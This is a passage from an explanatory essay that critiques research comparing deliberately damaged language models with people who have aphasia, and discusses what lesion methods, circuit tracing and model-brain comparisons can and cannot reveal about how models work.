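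Many of the lesions did very little. Roll and colleagues report that damage beyond about 70% of the way through a model had almost no effect on its symptoms, and a quarter of the lesions removed only 25% of a single matrix. Two of the five models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions had 81% fewer symptoms. The battery's creators had warned that base models might do poorly on it whatever their linguistic ability, because a base model may respond to a question by continuing the text in another direction.

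The repetition loops depend heavily on how the program picks tokens. When the researchers sampled Gemma's output from several probable tokens and penalised repetition, the loops after gate damage disappeared. The excess of "other" symptoms also came mainly from a few models. A confidence interval that allows for differences between models and between AphasiaBank collections runs from 41 points more of these symptoms in models to 2 points more in people.

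Healthy people also restart sentences when they talk, but edited text seldom shows this, so some of the gap in fluency between patients and models may be a difference between speech and writing. A fairer comparison would subtract healthy speakers' symptom rates from patients' rates, and undamaged models' rates from damaged models' rates. The researchers label healthy speakers separately, so they could do this calculation.

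Patients' symptoms also occur together more than models' do. In the texts that the pathologists labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms had a correlation above 0.2 in people, compared with three pairs in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the template of a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts. This comparison doesn't depend on Gemini. However, the model texts came from older damaged models such as GPT-2, and rare symptoms have little chance to occur together.

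Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain happens to be organised and are not inherent in the structure of language. They may well be right, and the scarcity of phonemic errors in LLaVA is consistent with this. But these averages are weak evidence for it, because lesions that change almost nothing can't show how a language system breaks down.

### Where the damage was

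Damaging the attention matrices produced slightly different symptoms from damaging the feed-forward matrices. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. To compare the mix of symptoms, the researchers squared the difference in rate for each of the 21 symptoms, added the squares and took the square root. The result was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. Unclear meaning, which was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage, accounted for most of the difference.

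The difference held up in many checks, including comparisons of lesions that changed the models' predictions by similar amounts. But it is a difference between averages. When a classifier used the symptoms of a single lesion to predict which part of an unfamiliar model was damaged, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also states that attention damage especially impairs phonology and fluency, but false starts, a fluency symptom, were about one point more common after feed-forward damage.

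Roll and colleagues observe that query and key damage have similar effects, as do value and output damage, and tentatively suggest that this is because each pair shares a job. For complete lesions, the similarity follows from arithmetic. If all the weights in the gate, up or down matrix are zero, the feed-forward part adds nothing to the token's numbers, so the model gives the same answers whichever of the three is zeroed. Zeroing the value or output matrix also removes attention's contribution. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes every match equal, so the layer takes a plain average over the tokens. The seven complete lesions therefore have only three distinct effects, and only partial lesions can show whether matrices with related jobs behave alike. For example, in one of the researchers' checks, the reported results for gate and up damage are identical at 100% but differ at 75%.

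Symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Short sentences and missing function words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and several semantic symptoms peaked in the first half of the model. Phonological and fluency symptoms, such as false starts, peaked about 60% of the way through. This order is surprising if one expects a model to process the form of words before their meaning. Roll and colleagues speculate that early layers determine grammar and meaning, and later layers determine the wording.

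The severity of the damage could also explain the order. Damage to early layers does the most harm, and badly damaged models tend to write fragments such as "the, the, the", which count as short and unclear. A model has to work fairly well to write a sentence with a false start. The late peak for phonological symptoms also rests on little data. Each of these symptoms appeared in an average of 0.2% of the 112,426 answers, or only about 200, and the researchers rescaled each symptom to its own maximum before comparing depths.

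Both laboratories found that early layers were the most vulnerable, the South Carolina group in its later studies of the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Noise, size and the choice of test

In a July study, Yang and colleagues matched LLaVA's naming errors to those of 278 patients. They list four differences between their work and the Stanford study by Roll and colleagues. They use pictures, match individual patients instead of coarse diagnostic labels, apply graded noise instead of zeros, and claim only that the outputs correspond. The second and third contrasts are overstated, because Roll and colleagues also criticise coarse labels and use graded lesions.

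The South Carolina team partly answered whether zeros or noise make a model look more human by trying both on LLaVA with the same naming test and 81 patients. The table shows how many patients had a matching damaged model.

| Type of damage | At least six of seven categories | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.7% | 36.5% |
| "Ablation" | 56.2% | 26.5% |
| "Zero" | 54.2% | 6.7% |

Noise did best, and it also leads in a second, higher set of figures in the same supplement. But Yang and colleagues describe ablation and zeroing as two ways of completely silencing the same units, so the two should give nearly the same results. Their 20-point gap in exact matches is twice the gap between noise and ablation, so something besides the type of damage affected the results. The noise search also had more distinct lesions to choose from, because it covered 11 noise levels, while silencing a unit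 has no levels.

Even with zeroed weights, more than half of the patients had a match in six categories, so using zeros instead of noise doesn't make the South Carolina result reproduce the Stanford one. Roll and colleagues also replaced weights with the average of their matrix instead of zeros, and got similar results. But that average is so close to zero that the two lesions are almost the same, so the check shows little about noise. The missing experiment is to add South Carolina's noise to the five small models and score the answers with the Text Aphasia Battery.

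The effect of size is harder to separate from the extent of the damage. When Roll and colleagues tested a model with seven billion parameters, damage to one layer produced no detectable symptoms. They had to damage several layers at once, and removing 25% of the gate weights then led to loops in 41% of answers. LLaVA is larger, yet noise in a single layer can severely impair it, probably because the noise affects all seven of the layer's matrices and makes many weights larger. To isolate the effect of size, researchers could damage small and large models from one family until each loses the same share of correct answers, then compare their errors.

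The choice of test probably matters more. A picture-naming test requires a one-word answer and sorts every answer into one of seven categories, so a model has few ways to fail that would look inhuman. An off-topic answer would count as an unrelated word, and a description would count as no response. The most common symptoms in the Stanford study could therefore hardly show up in the South Carolina data.

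The reverse is true of word-finding trouble. People with aphasia tell the listener that they can't find a word, or hesitate and talk around it, and Gemini labels this as anomia. A damaged model usually writes another word without comment. The naming test counts this as a failure to name the picture, but the Text Aphasia Battery may record no anomia. The low anomia rate of 0.3% could therefore partly reflect how models express the problem.

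Researchers could swap the tests between the models to see how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from the models. A damaged LLaVA can describe a picture in several sentences, which Gemini could label for the 21 symptoms. The small text-only models can't see drawings, but they could name objects from definitions ("a woolly farm animal"), and the South Carolina program could sort their answers. If LLaVA then looped and drifted like the small models, the choice of test would explain much of the disagreement.

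### Overall proportions and nearest neighbours

The two laboratories also asked different statistical questions, whose answers can differ even for the same data. Suppose that patients' shares of semantic errors are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, with an average of 20%. Suppose also that 900 of 1,000 damaged models make no semantic errors, and the other 100 are spread evenly over the same range as the patients. The models' average is then 2%, so their overall proportions are very different from the patients', but every patient's share is within half a percentage point of some damaged model's.

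Roll and colleagues compare the averages. In the South Carolina studies, Fridriksson and colleagues looked for the patients nearest to each damaged model, and Yang and colleagues looked for the damaged model nearest to each patient. Such searches can succeed even if most lesions produce nothing like aphasia.

LLaVA's overall proportions of error types were not very humanlike either. Yang and colleagues report that neologisms made up between 50% and 81% of the model's errors in every one of its 40 layers. In their patients, the figure was about 15%, or 26% if failures to respond are excluded. The South Carolina data would therefore give much the same answer to the Stanford study's question as the Stanford data did.

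Nobody has yet used the Stanford data to answer South Carolina's question. The closest analysis compares the average symptom profile from damaging each matrix with the average profile for each type of aphasia, using a measure that is 1 when the same symptoms stand out in both. The best match, at 0.81, was between key damage and anomic aphasia, a mild form in which the main problem is finding words. Only this match remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But key damage also scored 0.70 with healthy speakers, so much of the resemblance may be unrelated to aphasia.

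Researchers could do a proper search without damaging any more models. Roll and colleagues have released the models' answers and symptom labels, and researchers can apply to AphasiaBank for the transcripts. They would drop the lesions that leave a model's symptoms unchanged, find the speaker nearest to each remaining profile, and check whether the distance is as small as the distance between one patient and the next. Repeating the search on profiles with shuffled symptom labels would show how often a match that close occurs by chance.

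## What damage can reveal about circuits in a model

In interpretability research, a circuit is a specific set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Someone who has mapped a circuit should be able to list its components and explain what each passes to the next. Fridriksson and colleagues don't claim to have done this, though some press coverage described their South Carolina experiments as mapping a model's language circuits. Their preprint mentions circuits in passing, as parts of a model that a future compression method should preserve.

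The experiment gives a mix of errors for each damaged version of Vicuna, and a predicted brain lesion for each mix. Each layer of the model contains 40 attention heads, which each gather information from earlier tokens in their own way, and nearly 14,000 neurons. The noise disturbs randomly selected weights throughout a layer, so the results cannot single out any part of the model smaller than that.

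### What a traced circuit looks like

In 2022 a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, traced the circuit that a small version of GPT-2 uses to predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John", and later heads copy the remaining name. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, spread over most of its 12 layers. Adding noise to one layer would damage a few of these heads along with everything else in that layer, so it would affect parts of many circuits but perhaps no entire circuit.

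In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a finer method called circuit tracing. It follows features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to stand for one thing, such as Texas. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers train a substitute for the feed-forward parts of the model, which rebuilds their output from a small number of features at a time.
2. They run a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer.
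3. They discard the features that add little, which leaves a diagram of the route from prompt to answer.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would have been very unlikely if they had picked the wrong features. By contrast, when random noise makes Vicuna call peas "corn", the error fits many accounts of how the model finds words.

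Circuit tracing also has large gaps. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram covers only one prompt, the substitute model used for tracing misses some of the original model's activity, and the method doesn't explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another.

By late 2026, two leading teams had moved away from trying to map models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind, said the team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now favours research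 likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms in full, but was having more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these translation tools to monitor its models, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

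Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers, though it still gives only a partial view. The original lens used a table of how much later numbers in the model change when earlier ones change slightly, averaged over many positions in a text. Some positions were noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readouts. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For the Dallas question, a good lens should show "Texas" somewhere in the middle layers, but it would not show which components put "Texas" there or which ones used it.

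"Mapping language circuits" would therefore overstate even the work of teams that study individual features. Damaging a model can still contribute to such a map, but several well-known problems limit what researchers can infer from the damage.

### When other components make up for the loss

Damaging a component changes little if another component takes over its work, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the damaged component does nothing. When the Redwood team disabled the main heads that copy the name "Mary", the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, had started to copy the name.

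In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in whole attention layers of a model with seven billion parameters. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly raised the score of the model's answer, and by how far the score fell when they removed that output. The two measures often disagreed, because later layers behaved differently when an earlier one was missing. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

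Some of this compensation occurs because a model rescales its list of numbers to a standard size before making its prediction. In an example with invented numbers, the list has two entries, 6 for "sheep" and 8 for everything else. Rescaling divides both by the length of the list, √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the entry for "sheep" becomes 0.6. Removing a component that contributed 3 to the first entry and 2 to the second leaves 3 and 6, with a length of about 6.7, so the entry for "sheep" becomes 0.45 after rescaling. The removal halves the model's evidence for "sheep" but lowers the rescaled entry by only about a quarter.

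Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that rescaling could make up for up to 30% of an attention head's direct contribution. They also found that compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

Fridriksson and colleagues have a reasonable reply. They describe strokes as revealing which computations the remaining brain tissue cannot adequately take over. By that definition, a layer is dispensable if the model can compensate for its loss. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove the layer, but someone mapping a circuit wants to know what the layer does while the model is intact.

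Human brains compensate too. *Study: Brain flexibly adapts to disruption* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw, reports that when researchers disrupted a language region, more distant control regions became more active. But Vicuna's remaining components can respond only within a single run, using the weights they already have, while patients with chronic aphasia have often had years to relearn words and find ways around their difficulties. The comparison is therefore between a model immediately after an injury and people in the later stages of recovery. Patients tested in the first days after a stroke would be a closer match, although swelling and general illness would affect their answers.

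Researchers can look for hidden roles by damaging components in pairs. Vicuna's 40 layers form 780 pairs, few enough to test at one or two noise levels. Two lesions would usually do more harm than one, so a pair would be evidence of a hidden role only if its harm were clearly greater than the sum of the two separate effects.

### Damage that misleads the later layers

A model may be less able to compensate for noise in a layer than for the layer's removal, because a noisy layer keeps adding wrong signals that the rest of the model has to counteract. This creates the opposite risk of making a layer look more important than it is. If noise in layer 10 gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, the model may fail to name a sheep even if layer 10 normally contributes nothing to naming sheep.

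In 2024 Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed a way to separate the effects of lost information and misleading input. They replaced a component's output with one fixed value for every prompt, and chose the value that did the least harm. Like zero, this value carries no information about the prompt, so the model loses the same information either way. For typical components of GPT-2, the best fixed value did much less harm than zero, so most of the harm from zeros must have come from giving later components misleading input.

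This complicates the South Carolina results. Noise matched more patients than zeros did, but it may reveal less about what a particular layer does, because it adds wrong signals and zeros add none.

Many interpretability researchers avoid the problem by substituting realistic activity. For example, they could show LLaVA a picture of a sheep but replace what one layer adds with what the same layer added for a picture of a tractor. If the model then outputs "tractor", that layer carries information about which object is in the picture. If it still outputs "sheep", the information may also be in other layers, or it may not be in that layer at all. Later layers have received values like these before, although perhaps not in combination with the rest of the activity for a sheep.

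One argument for using noise is that strokes also disturb healthy tissue. Neurologists have known for more than a century that an injury can reduce activity in distant regions that used to receive signals from the damaged area. These effects presumably contribute to patients' errors, so a lesion method for models needn't eliminate similar effects entirely.

A short period of retraining could show how large the effect is in Vicuna. The researchers would leave the damaged layer unchanged and train the others on a little ordinary text without the test words. If the model could soon name pictures again, the noise had probably disrupted the other layers more than it had destroyed knowledge of the words. Slow recovery would suggest that the damaged layer had held something the model needed.

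### Opposite deficits without separate modules

Even clean, specific damage can be misleading. Some people with brain damage read concrete words such as "chair" much better than abstract words such as "truth", and a few show the reverse. Neurologists call this pair of opposite deficits a double dissociation and have often taken it as evidence that the brain handles the two abilities in separate modules.

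Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed in 1991 that errors can be a poor guide to where damage is. They trained a small network to turn the letters of 40 short words into features of meaning. Some people with a severe reading disorder make both errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog", and errors of appearance, such as reading "cat" as "cot". A single lesion almost anywhere in the network led to both kinds, so the presence of either kind did not show whether the damage was near the letters or near the meanings.

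The network reads a word by starting with a rough version of its meaning and adjusting it step by step until it settles into a stable pattern. Words with similar spellings start from similar rough versions, and words with similar meanings have similar stable patterns. So damage at any stage can make the network settle into the pattern for a word that is close in either spelling or meaning.

David Plaut and Shallice later built a network in which concrete words had many features of meaning and abstract words had few. Damage to the connections leading from letters to meanings impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the connections that refine a rough meaning impaired concrete words more. The network showed this double dissociation even though it had no module for either kind of word and both sets of connections served all the words. Concrete words had come to depend more on the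 refining connections because they had more features.

Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) examined the individual lesions behind these averages. Lesions of the same size in the same place sometimes had very different effects, depending on which connections they hit. A researcher who saw only two of these networks could easily have concluded that different modules were damaged.

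The same problem would affect the reverse mapping that Fridriksson and colleagues propose, even if patients with different deficits matched damage in different layers. Layers can differ in how much they affect each type of error without any of them being responsible for meanings or sounds. The 50 random draws that Yang and colleagues made at each setting could help show whether layers differ, since the difference between layers would have to be larger than the difference between draws at the same layer.

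Double dissociations are still useful because they rule out the possibility that one task is just harder than the other, and Plaut's network did have a real division of labour between its two sets of connections. But the deficits couldn't show what that division was. Someone who saw only the damaged network's scores would have described it as a split between concrete and abstract words, but the network's builders knew it was closer to a split between getting a rough meaning and refining it.

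### Lesions in a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the logic of lesion studies to a system that people understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip from an early Atari games console. They removed each of its roughly 3,500 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Almost half of the removals had no effect, and a similar number stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games.

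Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong alone. They did simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to be critical for that game under the conditions of the test. The usual reasoning would have wrongly identified them as Donkey Kong transistors, even though Jonas and Kording had perfect control of the damage and could repeat it exactly.

Damage to Vicuna's middle layers leads to semantic errors, but concluding that these layers store word meanings could be a similar mistake. They might do something more general that picture naming requires, such as choosing between close alternatives.

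Part of the trouble was that Jonas and Kording used games as tests. If they had tested the chip on adding, comparing and moving numbers, the same lesions might well have led them to the circuit that adds. Clinicians similarly compare naming with repetition or comprehension to find the step that has failed. Fridriksson and colleagues have so far used two tests that both end with producing a word, which is closer to watching two similar games. According to their preprint, they also have records of their patients' comprehension, grammar, reading, writing and non-verbal abilities, and hope to extend the method to these.

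A microprocessor is also an imperfect stand-in for a brain or a language model because it has few spare parts, while trained networks can often work around small losses. A more direct check would use a language model whose circuits are known in advance. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts simple programs into the weights of a small transformer, the same type of network as Vicuna. A researcher could add the noise from the South Carolina study to each layer of such a network, guess from the errors what each layer does, and compare the guesses with the program.

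### Whether similar behaviour means a similar mechanism

Even if researchers knew exactly what each of Vicuna's layers did, they would still have to show that the brain does the same thing. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that both systems represent language as patterns of activity spread over many units, with no single unit standing for a word or a rule. In their account, sounds, grammar and meaning are mixed together in the same patterns.

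Some of the evidence comes from electrodes that recorded people's brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Researchers compared these recordings with the internal activity of Whisper, a program that turns speech into text. Whisper's activity predicted brain activity much better than labels such as phonemes and parts of speech did. Its early, sound-based activity best predicted activity in brain areas for hearing and movement, and its later, word-based activity best predicted activity in higher-level language areas.

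Murphy argued against this line of thinking in September 2026, saying that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. For example, two calculators can give the same answer for every product up to 12 × 12 even if one looks the answers up in a table and the other adds repeatedly, so those answers alone can't show which method each calculator uses.

Damage might distinguish a calculator that looks up products in a table from one that computes them by repeated addition, which is the best argument for using lesions in this debate. Deleting a table entry would spoil one product, such as 7 × 8, and leave the rest intact. A fault in the adding step would spoil many products, more often those that take many additions. Errors can therefore reveal more about a mechanism than correct answers do. But knowing only that each calculator got 10% of the answers wrong would not help tell them apart.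 BLUM sorts errors into six types rather than relying on a single error rate, but it too ignores which items went wrong.

Nastase and colleagues claim that models and brains converged on the same type of code. They accept that a match between a model's activity and the brain's doesn't by itself show a similar architecture or algorithm, and they list differences in wiring, learning and training data. Murphy's objection doesn't refute their claim, but it does mean the match can't prove that a model and a brain process a sentence through the same steps. The brain-imaging study that Dolan describes also suggests that the two can differ even if their codes have a broadly similar format, at least when word order determines who did what to whom.

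Other researchers are more optimistic. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to expect different systems to converge on similar mechanisms. Its main precedent is vision, where artificial networks and the brain's visual system show striking parallels. It treats what a model has learned as a source of good hypotheses about the brain, though researchers would still have to test them.

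It is unclear what would count as passing such a test. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that no criterion yet separates a real match in mechanism from a superficial correlation, because the stages of language processing in the brain are poorly understood. It cites work by Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues, who reanalysed a well-known set of brain scans and found that simple properties, such as a sentence's length and its position in a passage, explained much of the apparent match with language models. In lesion studies, overall severity could similarly make any two badly impaired systems look alike.

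*Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) treats a match between models and brains as evidence that narrows the range of plausible theories, which is more than mere correlation but less than proof of a shared mechanism. This seems right when the match could have failed. If invented error profiles also pass the BLUM comparison, as seems possible, then passing it would not provide even this level of evidence.

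Lesions could also test Nastase's own theory. If language is spread evenly over a network, random damage should impair all language abilities together. Vicuna roughly fits this, since its errors followed the same order whether the damage was in early, middle or late layers. People with small brain injuries, by contrast, can lose one ability and keep others. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that language models may need sparser activity, or a layout in which units with similar functions are close together, as in the brain. A researcher could train a model with such a layout, damage one patch at a time and see whether selective deficits appear.

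### From correlation to cause and effect

Fridriksson's claim that his approach establishes cause and effect for the first time combines several links that rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Link | How the team established it |
|---|---|
| Noise in a layer and the model's errors | Experiment: the same model takes the same test with and without noise |
| A stroke and a patient's errors | Natural experiment: strokes are not assigned at random |
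| Patients' errors and the location of their lesions | Correlation between patients |
| The model's predicted lesion and the lesions of similar patients | Correlation between brain regions |

The evidence that damage causes the model's errors is very strong, and in some ways better than anything available in neurology, because the team can undo the damage and repeat it. If the model says "sheep" without noise but "goat" when the team adds noise to a layer, the noise caused the error. But this doesn't settle what the layer normally does.

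There is little doubt that strokes cause aphasia, but it is harder to determine which part of a large lesion causes which symptom. Researchers are still revising their answers. *Where Does Language Originate in the Brain?* (Hashemi, 2026) describes the most recent revision, which concerns Wernicke's area.

Only the last two links connect the model to the brain, and both are correlations. Nobody intervened in one system and observed a change in the other. A stone in a horse's hoof and sand in a car's engine both slow a journey, but that doesn't show that the horse and the car move in the same way. Fridriksson's claim is therefore correct within each system but wrong for the comparison between them. His approach still improves on comparing brain scans with a model's activity, because the errors in both systems show what happens when something necessary fails.

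The preprint is inconsistent about what humanlike errors show. In the introduction, Fridriksson and colleagues write that such errors after damage to a component are evidence that it performs computations related to those of the corresponding brain region. A few pages later, they write that a match doesn't imply an equivalent mechanism. They also say a strength of BLUM is that it can show "where behavioral similarity masks mechanistic divergence". The scoring can't show this, because it treats a silent model and a silent patient as alike. The researchers recognised that the two silences might differ because they knew how the model generates text.

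Applying the same intervention to patients and damaged models would bring the comparison closer to a causal test. Speech therapists often help a patient who is stuck on "sheep" by giving the first sound, "sh". Researchers could give the damaged model the first letters. If the cue helped patients and their matched models about equally and on the same words, it would be more plausible that they share a type of failure. If it helped only the patients, they and the models would differ in a way that the matching error totals did not show.

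Fridriksson and colleagues also suggest using BLUM to check claims made with other methods. If an analysis of activity indicates that certain layers represent meaning, damaging those layers should cause semantic errors and yield predicted lesions in the ventral stream. This would work better with traced features than with whole layers. Researchers could trace the features that LLaVA uses to name a sheep, then test this proposed circuit by suppressing only those features and, as a control, suppressing equally active features chosen at random. They would need to predict the errors beforehand, much as Anthropic's researchers predicted "Sacramento". Comparing the errors with those of patients could then show whether people fail in the same way.

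A map of circuits would have to describe structures, but in his remarks to Europa Press, Fridriksson claimed only that patterns of failure correspond.
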